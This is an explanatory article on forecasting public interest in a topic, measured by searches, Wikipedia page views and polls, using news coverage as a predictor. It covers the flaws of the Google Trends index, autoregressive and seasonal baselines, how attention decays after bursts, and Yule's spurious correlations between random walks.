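# Forecasting public interest from news coverage: when media signals help and when correlation misleads

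## What is being forecast, and what counts as a media signal?

Public interest is the attention that people pay to a topic. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they track Google searches, Wikipedia page views and poll answers over time. Forecasting public interest means estimating a later value of one of these series. News coverage seems likely to help, because people often look up what they have just heard about, and many forecasters have added numbers computed from the news to their models. These numbers, called media signals, measure either news volume (the count of stories on a topic or their share of all stories in a period) or news tone (a score for how positive or negative the coverage is).

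Suppose a measles outbreak leads the American news one Friday, and a health department wants to know how heavily people will search for "measles" over the following week. Friday is the forecast origin, the date on which the forecaster has to commit to a number. The horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast looks, is one week. The forecaster has past search figures, a calendar and a count of the week's measles stories. The simplest forecast ignores the stories and assumes that next week's search volume will equal this week's. This is called a persistence forecast, and it is one kind of baseline, a forecast that uses only the calendar and past values of the quantity being forecast. A new predictor, such as the story count, is worth adding only if it reduces the error below the baseline's.

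Public interest is harder to forecast because surges in searches are often brief. Google's Trending Now list shows searches that are currently surging, but keeps only seven days of data. For *GoogleTrendArchive*, Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) saved the list daily for over a year across 125 countries and collected 7.6 million surges. The median surge lasted 3.3 hours and the longest just under two days. These figures leave out any lingering interest, which for an outbreak can stay somewhat raised for weeks after Google stops flagging it. Still, a topic chosen because it is in today's headlines is probably close to its peak.

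### Searches, page views and polls

Google Trends, a free tool that shows how often people search for a term, has data going back to 2004 and can narrow results to single cities and hours. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons reviewed 360 studies that used the tool and found that 60 percent treated it as a measure of how salient an issue was. Researchers find it appealing because Google handles over 90 percent of the world's web searches, the data arrive almost immediately, and people search for things they would not tell an interviewer about.

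Search figures don't show why people searched. A parent with a feverish child, a student writing an essay and someone looking for an argument about vaccines all count the same. Someone curious about the pandemic in 2020 might have typed "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", and a researcher who tracked only one of these terms would have mistaken a change in vocabulary for a change in interest. Google's "topics" combine spellings, translations and related phrases, but Google does not disclose which phrases it includes (Moon and Barlev, 2026, *Google search data for psychological scientists*). Hölzl and colleagues compared a topic with the single keyword it ought to contain and found that the topic sometimes scored lower, which should be impossible. Google's users are also a self-selected group whose make-up changes over the years.

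Wikipedia page views are simpler because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes them as plain counts, without sampling or rescaling. Horta Ribeiro, Zannettou and colleagues (2021), in *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?*, mention uses ranging from information-seeking during the COVID-19 pandemic to election prediction. The standard counts are grouped by language edition, so English views combine readers in Ohio and Nigeria. They also miss people who found the answer on the search page and didn't click through. A new event may not have an article on the day it matters most.

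Pollsters measure public interest by asking people directly. Gallup, for example, regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Unlike either of the online measures, the sample represents the adult population. But the answers arrive monthly at best, and a respondent who names inflation is less likely to mention measles, even if he is following the outbreak closely. The question captures worry but mostly misses curiosity. In a sample of 1,000, a topic that 3 percent of people name has a sampling margin of roughly one point either way, so a real rise from 3 to 4 percent is hard to distinguish from sampling error.

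These measures may not agree. Hölzl and colleagues cite work by political scientist Jonathan Mellon, who found that carefully checked search terms tracked the salience of immigration, terrorism and the economy, but many terms that seemed just as sensible did not.

### How the Google Trends index is made

Most of the evidence on forecasting public interest uses the Google Trends index, and its construction has odd consequences for anyone who wants to predict it. According to Google, the company starts from a sample of its searches, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. The value 100 goes to the highest point in the window that the user requested. If $s_t$ is the term's share of sampled searches in period $t$, and $W$ is the window, then

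$$I_t = \text{round}\left(100 \times \frac{s_t}{\max_{u \in W} s_u}\right).$$

A rising index therefore means a rising share, which can happen while the number of searches falls. (The common denominator also ties unrelated topics together, since a surge in one lowers the share of all the others.) The maximum in the formula causes the most immediate trouble. Take invented figures for "measles", and two requests that a forecaster makes a week apart:

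| Week | Searches per million | Index, requested after week 4 | Index, requested after week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 75 | 38 |
| 4 | 24 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 80 | – | 100 |

Week 4 drops from 60 to 30 even though the searches made that week have not changed. On the older scale, week 5 would be 200, a value the index cannot take. A forecast of 60 for week 5, made at the end of week 4, misses by 140 points on the older scale. On the newer scale, the same forecast becomes 30 and misses by 70. Ratios between weeks stay the same apart from rounding, so a percentage change, such as "20 percent below last week", is a safer forecast than a number of index points. Another remedy is to put every request on a common scale. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this with G-TAB, which calibrates each search term against a bank of reference queries.

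A week's index value can also change when the window stays fixed, because Google replaces its sample of searches. Cebrián and Domenech, in *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data*, give a simplified example with three periods. The full set of searches would yield index values of 67, 100 and 67, but the sample yields 0, 100 and 33.

People did search during the period shown by that leading zero. A zero can appear because the sample contained none of the searches, because their share was small enough relative to the peak to round down to zero, or because Google suppresses low volumes to protect privacy. Google now also adds random noise to the figures, and warns that a one-off spike in a rare term may reflect only noise and no actual searches.

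The best evidence that the zeros hide real searches comes from *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025). In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were 96, 63 and 86 percent zeros. Adding the three series together left 60 percent zeros, but a single query joining the terms with "or" returned only 40 percent. The difference consists of searches that Google had hidden when each term was queried separately.

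### How much the copies disagree

The size of the sampling error depends on how many searches for the term fall into the sample, a figure Google does not publish. Cebrián and Domenech simulated the error with two invented terms, one averaging 200 appearances per period and the other 20, and drew each series 20 times. The random spread of a count, as a share of the count, is about one over its square root, so the expected spread is 7 percent for the common term and 22 percent for the rare one. Averaging several downloads reduces the error. The average of ten downloads of the common term had a correlation of 0.997 with the true series. (Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, where 1 means in perfect step.) Even the average of twenty downloads of the rare term had a lower correlation.

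When several downloads are averaged, the peak falls in a different period in each one, so the average never reaches 100. For the rare term, one download ranged from 18 to 100, while the average of twenty ranged from 27.1 to 81.3. A forecaster who compares this week's single download with a smooth history averaged from twenty is therefore using two different scales.

Results from real requests vary much as they do in the simulation, and sometimes more. Behnen, Kessler and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, sent identical requests for three German words over several weeks. For "sofa", the most searched, daily values varied by an average of 5.8 percent of their mean and weekly values by 1.7 percent. For "Kurzarbeit" (short-time work), the rarest, daily values varied by 34 percent and weekly values by 75 percent, largely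 because the series flipped between zero and small positive numbers. Google had told them that such deviations would be marginal and would affect only rare terms. But rarity explained only between a quarter and a half of the inconsistency, and in hourly data "sofa" was the least stable of the three. Results were least consistent for requests covering eight months or less, for which Google returns daily or hourly values.

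For common terms the problem can nearly disappear. Cebrián and Domenech cite a study in which 24 downloads for "jobs" correlated at 0.99 or higher. Their own earlier downloads of queries about Austrian cities correlated at 0.79 to 0.94. Downloads for "measles" across the whole United States are probably closer to the first case, and those for a single small state may be closer to the second.

Google has also changed how it produces the data. In 2011 it changed how it determines where searches come from, and in 2016 and 2022 it changed how it collects the data. It has said little about the effects. Djorno, Santillana and Yang downloaded data for the same 161 search terms in 52 locations every two weeks in early 2024. The share of values that were zero rose from 64 percent on February 11 to 84 percent two weeks later and 87 percent by April 21.

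They also tested whether cleaning the data could repair it. They used searches to predict American flu hospitalizations one week ahead, over 80 weeks from October 2022 to April 2024. To clean the searches, they pooled related queries to remove zeros, smoothed the result using only past values, and removed long-run trends. Compared with a model that used hospitalizations alone, adding the cleaned searches cut average squared error by 58 percent nationally and 24 percent across the states, while adding raw searches raised it by 54 and 22 percent. The state result is firmer, because on the national series one statistical test could not distinguish the cleaned model from the baseline and another did so only narrowly. The set-up may also have contributed to the failure of the raw data, since each model could use up to 35 search series and had only 104 weeks to learn from, which makes it easy to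 fit noise. The journal version, Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2026), published under the same title, extended the horizon to three weeks and tried several kinds of model. Raw searches again often made the statistical models worse.

In that experiment the search series was the predictor, which a modeler may clean freely. In the measles task it is the target, so smoothing it changes what is being forecast. If it is left unsmoothed, some error is unavoidable, because no forecast can anticipate which searches will land in Google's sample. A careful forecaster downloads the target at least twice and checks how much the copies differ before interpreting a small improvement.

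### Counting stories and scoring their tone

Many media signals come from two archives, GDELT and Media Cloud. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, collects online news from around the world, machine-translates dozens of languages into English and adds new material every 15 minutes. Media Cloud, which university researchers built, collects stories from lists of outlets that users can choose by country or type. In either archive, a user enters a query such as "measles" and gets the number of matching stories each day or their share of all stories collected that day.

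Counting matching stories is a crude measure of coverage, because a story that mentions measles once in a history of vaccination counts the same as a front-page report on an outbreak. If 200 local sites run the same wire story, the count may rise by 200. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose, since 200 sites reach more readers than one.

GDELT calculates a story's tone as the percentage of its words that appear on a list of positive words minus the percentage that appear on a list of negative words. A 400-word story with 12 positive and 20 negative words scores 3 − 5 = −2. A daily tone series averages these scores over each day's matching stories. Because the score depends on vocabulary, a report that vaccination has halved measles deaths may score lower for containing "measles" and "deaths", even though the news is good.

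Changes in the set of sources do more damage, because they can look exactly like real changes in coverage. Suppose an archive collects 50,000 stories a day, 500 of them about measles, and then adds a batch of local papers that bring 25,000 more stories, 100 of them about measles. The count of measles stories rises by a fifth, from 500 to 600, while their share of all stories falls by a fifth, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, even though no editor has changed a decision. Broken feeds and new paywalls have the reverse effect because they remove stories. The usual protection is to use a fixed panel of outlets that the archive covered throughout the period, and to plot the total number of stories per day before trusting either figure. A fixed panel gradually becomes less representative, however, as outlets close and readers move elsewhere.

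### Explaining, nowcasting and forecasting

Let $y_t$ be the number of searches in week $t$ and $x_t$ the news volume in the same week. An analyst explaining past interest has both complete series and measures how much of the movement in $y_t$ goes with movement in $x_t$. A nowcast estimates $y_t$ when $x_t$ is available but $y_t$ is not. A forecast made in week $t$ estimates $y_{t+1}$ or a later value, using data no newer than $x_t$.

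Published results too often confuse explanation, nowcasting and forecasting. Suppose measles stories and measles searches correlate at 0.8 within the same week. The stories then explain much of the variation in searches. A same-week correlation like this could also support a nowcast of something published late, such as a poll released a month after the interviews. Google Flu Trends similarly used searches to estimate current flu levels ahead of the official count, but it badly overestimated the 2012–13 season. Nowcasting searches themselves has little point, since the index is available almost immediately. The correlation can't by itself forecast next week's searches, because that would require next week's stories, which depend on cases that doctors have not yet diagnosed.

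Information from the future can also leak into a test unnoticed. If a researcher downloads six years of the index today, every value is scaled to the peak, which may lie in the last year. If no value in the earlier years exceeds 30, a model trained on them has indirect information that a peak more than three times as large is coming. To avoid the same kind of leak, Djorno, Santillana and Yang used only past values when they smoothed their data.

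How hard the baseline is to beat depends on two properties of a series, its autocorrelation and whether it is stationary. Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own past, such as each week's value with the previous week's. When it is high, a persistence forecast does well. A series is stationary when its mean, variance and autocorrelation stay the same over time, so that what a model learned from old data still holds. Search series are often not stationary. In one group of flu-related searches in Alabama, a fitted trend accounted for 85 percent of the variation. In *Google Trends Data*, a method note on AI-related searches, the OECD advises that analysts may need to remove such trends first.

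Forecasts are usually scored by mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign. If the index for five weeks is 30, 34, 40, 36 and 50, the persistence forecasts for the last four are 30, 34, 40 and 36. Their errors are 4, 6, 4 and 14, which average 7 points. To beat them, a model that includes a story count needs an average error below 7 on the same four weeks. Both must be scored on the same download, because a later peak twice as high would rescale the index and halve the errors without improving the forecasts.

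## How well does public interest predict itself?

A persistence forecast uses only the latest value. Other baselines use more of the target's history or add calendar information, and which of them is hardest to beat depends on the topic.

### Forecasts from past values

Let $y_T$ be the latest value of the series and $\hat{y}_{T+h}$ the forecast for $h$ periods later. The persistence forecast is

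$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T.$$

If public interest follows a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step, no forecast from past values can beat repeating the latest value. The steps accumulate, so the variance of the error after $h$ periods is $h$ times the variance of one step, as *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) derives. The typical error is therefore twice as large four weeks ahead as one week ahead. If interest instead scatters at random around a fixed level, the best forecast is the average of past values, which is as accurate for next month as for next week.

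Interest in most topics falls somewhere between these cases, because a busy week tends to precede another busy week but the excitement fades. An autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own past values, can represent this. In its simplest form,

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = \mu + \phi\,(y_T - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the series and $\phi$ is the fraction of the current gap from the mean that survives to the next period. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives persistence, and $\phi = 0$ gives the average. Repeating the step $h$ times gives

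$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \mu + \phi^h\,(y_T - \mu).$$

Suppose the search index for "measles" has a mean of 40 and a coefficient of 0.8, and this week's value is 70, which is 30 points above the mean. Next week 24 of those points should remain, so the forecast is 64. It falls to 59.2 the week after and to about 52 by week four. The calculation is sound only if the series is stationary. If the outbreak has permanently raised interest to around 55, the forecasts will fall too low.

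A single coefficient also makes interest fade at a constant rate, which is often too fast. Abbar, Castillo and Sanfilippo (2018), in *To Post or Not to Post*, sorted about 12,400 articles from an international news website into 20 topics and measured how daily visits to each topic correlated with earlier visits. The average correlation was 0.70 at a distance of one day and 0.27 at seven days. With a single coefficient of 0.7, the seven-day figure would be $0.7^7$, or 0.08. The usual remedy is to include more past values:

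$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of $y_t$ that the past does not predict.

### Seasons and holidays

People search for sunscreen every summer, and the simplest way to use this is to repeat the value from one season ago:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}, \qquad h \le m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of periods in a season, such as 7 for daily data with a weekly cycle or 52 for weekly data with a yearly one. In *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, persistence is this seasonal forecast with $m = 1$. The seasonal forecast assumes that each season repeats the last, including any one-off events. If a measles outbreak raised searches last February, the forecast for this February includes the same increase.

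Seasonal ARIMA combines last year's pattern with recent news from the series itself. ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Integrated" means that the model may work with changes in the series instead of its level, which removes a trend, and the moving-average terms carry over part of the latest forecast errors. If $z_t$ is the series after $d$ rounds of taking differences, the non-seasonal model is

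$$z_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i z_{t-i} + \varepsilon_t + \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j \varepsilon_{t-j}.$$

The seasonal version adds terms of the same kinds at distances of $m$, $2m$ and so on, and may also subtract the value from one season ago. A small example is

$$y_t - y_{t-52} = \phi\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-53}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose searches for "flu" are at 45 this week. In the same week last year they were at 35, and a week later they rose to 50. With $\phi = 0.6$, the forecast for next week is last year's 50 plus six-tenths of the current 10-point gap, which is 56. This method works only if flu season arrives at about the same time each year. If the peak comes three weeks early, the forecast will be badly wrong.

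Seasonal ARIMA also uses up a full year of data when it subtracts last year's values, and fitting its seasonal terms takes a lot of computing time and memory. For these reasons, *ARIMA_PLUS* (2025), the forecasting system in Google's BigQuery database, instead extracts the seasonal pattern by smoothing and then fits an ordinary ARIMA model to what is left.

A regression can describe the season with a few smooth waves and give each holiday its own effect:

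$$y_t = a + bt + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\alpha_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{m} + \beta_k \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{m}\right] + \sum_j \gamma_j H_{j,t} + \eta_t.$$

The term $bt$ is a straight-line trend. One sine and cosine pair produces a single smooth rise and fall per season, and each additional pair allows a sharper shape. The dummy variable $H_{j,t}$ equals 1 when holiday $j$ falls in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the extra interest that the holiday brings. The remainder, $\eta_t$, may be autoregressive. The seasonal pattern here is the same every year, and the model can estimate a holiday's effect only if the data contain at least one earlier occurrence. *ARIMA_PLUS* uses smoothing instead of sine waves, partly because smoothing lets the seasonal pattern drift from one cycle to the next and partly because it can be made resistant to outliers.

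For many topics, the time of year predicts much of the public's interest. At Google, Shimshoni, Efron and Matias (2009), in *On the Predictability of Search Trends*, examined popular queries such as "ski", which peaks every winter. Summarizing the results, Matias (2010) reported that more than half of the most popular queries were predictable 12 months ahead, with an average error of about 12 percent. The share was 74 percent for health queries and 65 percent for travel, but only 35 percent for entertainment and 27 percent for social networks. News signals therefore have less to add to forecasts of interest in hay fever than in a film star. In simulations, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) found that a simple seasonal forecast, which repeats the last season's values, beat TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained forecasting model, on strongly seasonal series of every length.

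### What is left for a news signal

In the measles example, searches stand 30 points above their mean, and the autoregressive model already forecasts 64 for next week. If the value turns out to be 70, only the 6 points above the forecast are left for a news signal to explain.

The same reasoning limits how much any other predictor can contribute. If the simple autoregressive model is correct, it leaves a share $1 - \phi^{2h}$ of the variance of $y_{T+h}$ unexplained. With $\phi = 0.8$, that share is 36 percent one week ahead, 59 percent two weeks ahead and 83 percent four weeks ahead. Longer horizons leave more to explain, but today's story count is also less likely to help predict searches a month from now. Some of the unexplained variance is only sampling noise in Google's index.

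The standard way to add news is a regression with autoregressive errors. Let $x_t$ be the number of measles stories in week $t$ above the usual number:

$$y_{t+1} = c + \beta x_t + \eta_{t+1}, \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \phi\,\eta_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ is the number of index points that go with one extra story in the previous week. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the forecast

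$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = c + \phi\,(y_t - c) + \beta\,(x_t - \phi\,x_{t-1}).$$

The first two terms are the old autoregressive forecast. The last term is the contribution of the news, which depends on how this week's coverage compares with last week's. If $c = 40$, $\phi = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$, and there were 100 extra stories last week and 200 this week, the news adds $0.05 \times (200 - 80) = 6$ points and raises the forecast from 64 to 70. With 80 extra stories this week, the news would have added nothing, because coverage would have faded at the same rate as interest does in the model.

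*ARIMA_PLUS* pairs each value of the target with the predictors from the same period, so forecasting with it requires the predictors' future values, which are known for holidays but not for story counts. The equation above avoids this problem by using last week's stories as $x$. A forecast two weeks ahead would need story counts from two weeks before the target week.

### How interest fades after a burst

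Autoregressive models describe ordinary ups and downs better than bursts. After a burst, interest usually falls steeply for a few days and then much more slowly, and the shape of the fall depends partly on how the burst began.

Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, distinguished exogenous bursts of interest, which an outside event sets off, from endogenous bursts, which build up by word of mouth. Their exogenous example was searches for "tsunami", which jumped without warning after the Indian Ocean disaster of December 2004 and then declined slowly. Their endogenous example was searches for "Harry Potter movie", which climbed for weeks before the film's release and then fell almost symmetrically.

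Crane and Sornette tracked nearly 5 million YouTube videos for eight months. About 90 percent either attracted little activity or had views that looked random. In the remaining videos, roughly half a million, views after the peak followed a power law, falling in proportion to $1/t^p$, where $t$ is the time since the peak. In their explanation of the exponent $p$, people react to a prompt after delays of very different lengths, and each viewer may prompt others. If few viewers pass a video on, the theory gives $p = 1 + \theta$, where $\theta$ describes the spread of delays. If an outside event starts the burst and each viewer prompts about one more, $p = 1 - \theta$. If the burst grew by word of mouth alone, $p = 1 - 2\theta$. The most common exponents were 1.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\theta = 0.4$ fits all of them.

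The exponents imply very different futures. The table gives the interest left on later days as a share of its level one day after the peak:

| Origin of the burst | Exponent $p$ | Left on day 7 | Left on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little sharing | 1.4 | 7% | 1% |
| Outside event, wide sharing | 0.6 | 31% | 13% |
| Word of mouth | 0.2 | 68% | 51% |

This separation comes partly from the method, because Crane and Sornette sorted the videos by the share of views that fell on the peak day, and a video that fades quickly will nearly always have a high share. The growth before the peak is better evidence. Videos with exponents near 0.2 had built up audiences beforehand, while those near 0.6 and 1.4 had hardly grown, as the theory predicts. A forecaster can therefore find signs of a coming word-of-mouth burst in the target's own past, but not of an outside shock.

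News coverage can be that outside shock. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* describes an experiment in which Johansen and Sornette tracked downloads of their own papers after a newspaper printed the web address. The downloads declined with an exponent of 0.58, close to the middle value in the table. A later case gave an exponent near 1, so forecasters cannot assume a fixed value.

Aircraft crashes are purer outside shocks. In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) tracked daily views of 206 crash articles on English Wikipedia and 80 on Spanish Wikipedia for 50 days after the peak. They fitted three straight lines to the logarithm of views, so views decline exponentially in each phase, at a different rate each time. The first, steep phase typically ended after 3 to 10 days. On average, the fits explained 84 percent of the variation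 in the English series and 80 percent in the Spanish.

Neither the speed nor the length of the initial decline depended on the death toll. Peak views on English Wikipedia rose with the death toll, but only above about 40 deaths, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Across all the English articles, the death toll accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in peak views, and adding the airline's home region raised this to 28 percent. With deaths held equal, a crash involving a North American airline drew about 47 times as many views as one involving an African airline. So someone who has already seen the peak can use much the same decay curve for small and large crashes, but would have had trouble predicting the height of the peak.

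### Forecasts of Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia is the best-tested case, because many forecasters competed to predict its page views in a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle. They forecast daily views for about 145,000 series, 12 to 42 days ahead. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020), a review of six such contests, reports that the winning entry's error was 27 percent lower than that of persistence, and the 50th-place entry's was 18 percent lower. Persistence was the best simple forecast in this contest, ahead of the seasonal forecast, which repeats last week's value for the same weekday. The seasonal forecast did better than persistence in the other five contests, which covered shop sales and restaurant visits, and on the industrial data of *IND-Eval*, where persistence had an error about 22 percent larger. Wikipedia views have stronger trends and stronger day-to-day autocorrelation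 than comparable sales data, which probably explains the difference.

More elaborate methods improve forecasts only modestly. *Deep Learning in Multiple Multistep Time Series Prediction* (2017) reports an average error of 43.6 percent for a neural network and 46.5 percent for a benchmark that took the median of several weekly medians. Each error is divided by the average of the forecast and the actual value. The network did better on pages with a short-term trend, though it missed a sudden jump at the end of one. The medians were steadier on quiet pages.

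The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) reports results for classical methods on the Kaggle data. ARIMA had the lowest mean absolute error, 340 views a day. The Theta method, which blends a long-run trend with a weighted average of past values, had an error of 359, and the other two methods had errors of 363 and 403. A few very busy pages dominate these averages, since ARIMA's error on the median page was only 46. Theta does better than ARIMA when the errors are squared, which gives the largest ones more weight.

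Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *TailedTS*, studied hourly views of about 3 million pages in 2024 and found that roughly 5 percent of pages drew more than 70 percent of the traffic. The most useful hours from the previous week for their autoregressive model were the last few hours and the same hour one day, two days and one week before. These daily and weekly patterns were weaker on popular pages than on obscure ones, and popular pages are also the most likely to be in the news.

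Chen and colleagues also compared ways of fitting the model. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of squared errors, so a single large spike can distort every coefficient. On pages with 10,000 to 100,000 views a month, one-hour-ahead forecasts from a least-squares model had a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 1,163 views. Minimizing the sum of the square roots of the errors instead reduced this to 129. On pages with 100 to 1,000 views a month, the choice of method made almost no difference. On a popular topic, a news model could therefore outperform a badly fitted autoregressive baseline by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to news.

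Althoff, Borth and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis and Forecasting of Trending Topics in Online Media Streams*, looked only at topics that had just begun to trend, which is the hardest case. They took 516 episodes from September 2011 to September 2012, such as the Olympics and the death of Whitney Houston, and forecast daily Wikipedia views for the rest of a 14-day window. Their method searched the view histories of similar topics for the three stretches that best matched the topic's last two months, scaled them to its latest value and took the median. The forecast for the 2012 Olympics, for example, used the 2008 Summer Games, the 2010 Winter Games and the Euro 2012 football championship. The table gives root-mean-square errors in thousands of views, by the day on which they made the forecast:

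| Forecast | Day the topic emerged | 3 days later | 7 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 63.2 | 33.1 | 17.4 |
| Straight-line trend | 86.9 | 48.5 | 23.1 |
| Median curve of trending topics | 48.1 | 24.9 | 18.1 |
| Three matches from similar topics | 41.0 | 17.9 | 11.5 |

When a topic has just emerged, persistence is a poor forecast because it keeps interest at a level that usually does not last. The median curve did better because it includes the decline. A week later most of the decline was over, and persistence was again the best of the simple forecasts. Extending the recent trend in a straight line gave the worst forecast every day. The method that used similar topics had errors about a third smaller than those of persistence, both on the first day and a week later. Its average percentage error, which left out the worst 5 percent of cases, fell from 45 percent at the start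 of the window to 19 percent at the end.

### Turning points, one-off events and new topics

Forecasts from past values are weakest when people most want them, during spikes in interest. If interest in the earlier measles series, which has a mean of 40, is exactly 40 one week, the autoregressive forecast made that week is 40 for every later week. If searches then go to 70, 100 and back to 60, the one-week-ahead autoregressive forecasts miss by 30, 36 and 28 points, and persistence misses by 30, 30 and 40. Both methods forecast too low on the way up and too high on the way down, but they look very accurate in the quiet weeks that make up most of a year.

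Turning points can be detected only after they happen. *ARIMA_PLUS* looks for shifts in level by making a forecast at each past date and checking whether the errors over the next several periods are unusually large, so it cannot yet detect a shift that began yesterday. It also removes past spikes before fitting the trend, which keeps them from distorting the model but means that its forecasts never contain spikes.

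Interest in scheduled events is easier to forecast. Urman and colleagues classified the 50 biggest search trends of 2025 in each of 20 countries, and in most countries sport accounted for a large share, often 50 to 80 percent. The date of a match is known in advance, so a forecaster can mark it with a dummy variable, as for a holiday. Forecasts can miss the spike if the event is left out. In an example from *ARIMA_PLUS*, a model of views of the Wikipedia page on Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, included only American public holidays and missed the spike of May 2022. Knowing the date also doesn't determine the size of the spike, since a final between two famous teams may draw far more searches than last year's did.

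A calendar doesn't help predict accidents and sudden deaths. Althoff and colleagues report that when Whitney Houston died, about 2,000 times as many people as usual opened her Wikipedia page. They tried to predict only the attention that followed such events, not the events themselves. Even those predictions can fail. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their decay curves failed mostly when something new happened soon after a plane crash, such as the discovery of the flight recorder, and attention rose again.

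A new topic may have no history. Few people had heard of the cruise ship Costa Concordia before it sank in January 2012, so there was no average or seasonal pattern to estimate, and similar topics were the only guide. But useful history builds up quickly. Abbar and colleagues predicted how many visits a news article would receive in its first three days. Their forecasts made before publication, which used the popularity of similar articles and of the article's topic, had an average error of 11.5 percent. A standard method that used only the article's own early visits had an error of 9.6 percent after five minutes, 6.8 percent after an hour and 4.8 percent after six hours.

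## Why do unrelated time series correlate so strongly?

Public interest usually changes slowly, so it is easy to forecast from its own past, but it also often correlates strongly with unrelated series that change slowly. Udny Yule's 1926 paper *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* explained this problem. It compared two yearly series from 1866 to 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate, and found a correlation of 0.95.

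If each year were an independent draw, the correlation between two unrelated series would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations. For Yule's 46 years this is 0.147, so his correlation of 0.95 between church weddings and deaths is more than six standard deviations from zero. Yule put the odds against getting such a result by chance at many millions to one, but still thought the correlation meant nothing. He thought it would be absurd to argue that scientific progress had reduced both. He expected the correlation to vanish if anyone could observe both series for long enough.

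The mistake is treating the years as independent draws. The Church's share of marriages fell for years without a break, so each value was close to the one before, and the 46 yearly values contained far less information than 46 independent draws would.

A correlation is spurious when it reflects chance, trend, season or a shared cause instead of a link between the two series. Some statisticians reserve the word for shared causes and use Yule's term, nonsense correlation, for the rest. Seasons and shared events produce many spurious correlations in news data, but chance alone can produce strong ones when both series are persistent.

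### Why random walks tilt

The usual (Pearson) correlation between two series $x_t$ and $y_t$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the period observed. It is large and positive when both series tend to be above their averages at the same times, and large and negative when one tends to be above while the other is below.

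Yule worked out what these deviations look like in a sample of ten. Suppose the first value is 1,000 units above the sample average. If the values are independent, the other nine deviations must add up to −1,000, so each is expected to be about −111, whatever its position in the sample. In a random walk, the expected deviations of the second to tenth values are 684, 404, 158, −53, −228, −368, −474, −544 and −579. Each value contains all the earlier steps, so neighboring values tend to stay on the same side of the average, and the sample as a whole trends up or down.

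A second, independent random walk will also tend to tilt, and is equally likely to tilt up or down. If both walks tilt the same way, most of the products in the formula are positive and the correlation is large. If they tilt in opposite directions, the correlation is large and negative. The correlations average zero over many pairs of walks, but the correlation for a single pair is often far from zero.

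Yule tested this by hand. He drew playing cards, counting black as positive and red as negative, and calculated 600 correlations between samples of ten independent values. Their standard deviation was 0.32, as the ordinary theory predicts. He then drew numbered cardboard discs from a bag and kept a running total, which makes a random walk. The standard deviation of 600 correlations between these totals was 0.51.

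Slow movements can also hide a real relationship. Yule considered two smooth waves with a correlation of 0.5 over a full cycle, then looked at windows covering only a fifth of a cycle. The correlation is above 0.9 in 48 percent of these windows and below −0.8 in about 13 percent. A researcher has much the same problem with two years of search data on a topic whose popularity rises and falls over a decade.

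### Why longer series do not help

Chance correlations shrink as the sample grows if the observations are independent, but not if the series are random walks. A random walk over 100 weeks and one over 10,000 weeks look alike when scaled to the same width and height, because the longer walk has proportionately longer and larger swings. Rescaling doesn't change the correlation between two series, so the distribution of correlations is nearly the same at both lengths.

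Establishing the exact size of the effect took more than ninety years. In *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived a formula for the variance of the correlation between two independent random walks of unlimited length. The variance is about 0.241, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49, close to what Yule found with samples of ten. When they simulated walks of 10,000 steps, the middle 95 percent of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

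Analysts sometimes switch to rank correlations, which are less sensitive to spikes because they depend only on the order of the values. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of date pairs between which the two series moved in the same direction, minus the share between which they moved in opposite directions. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that neither solves the problem. As independent random walks get longer, the variance approaches about 0.222 for Spearman's coefficient and 0.108 for Kendall's. Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller than Spearman's or the ordinary correlation for the same strength of relationship, so its lower variance is less of an improvement than it appears.

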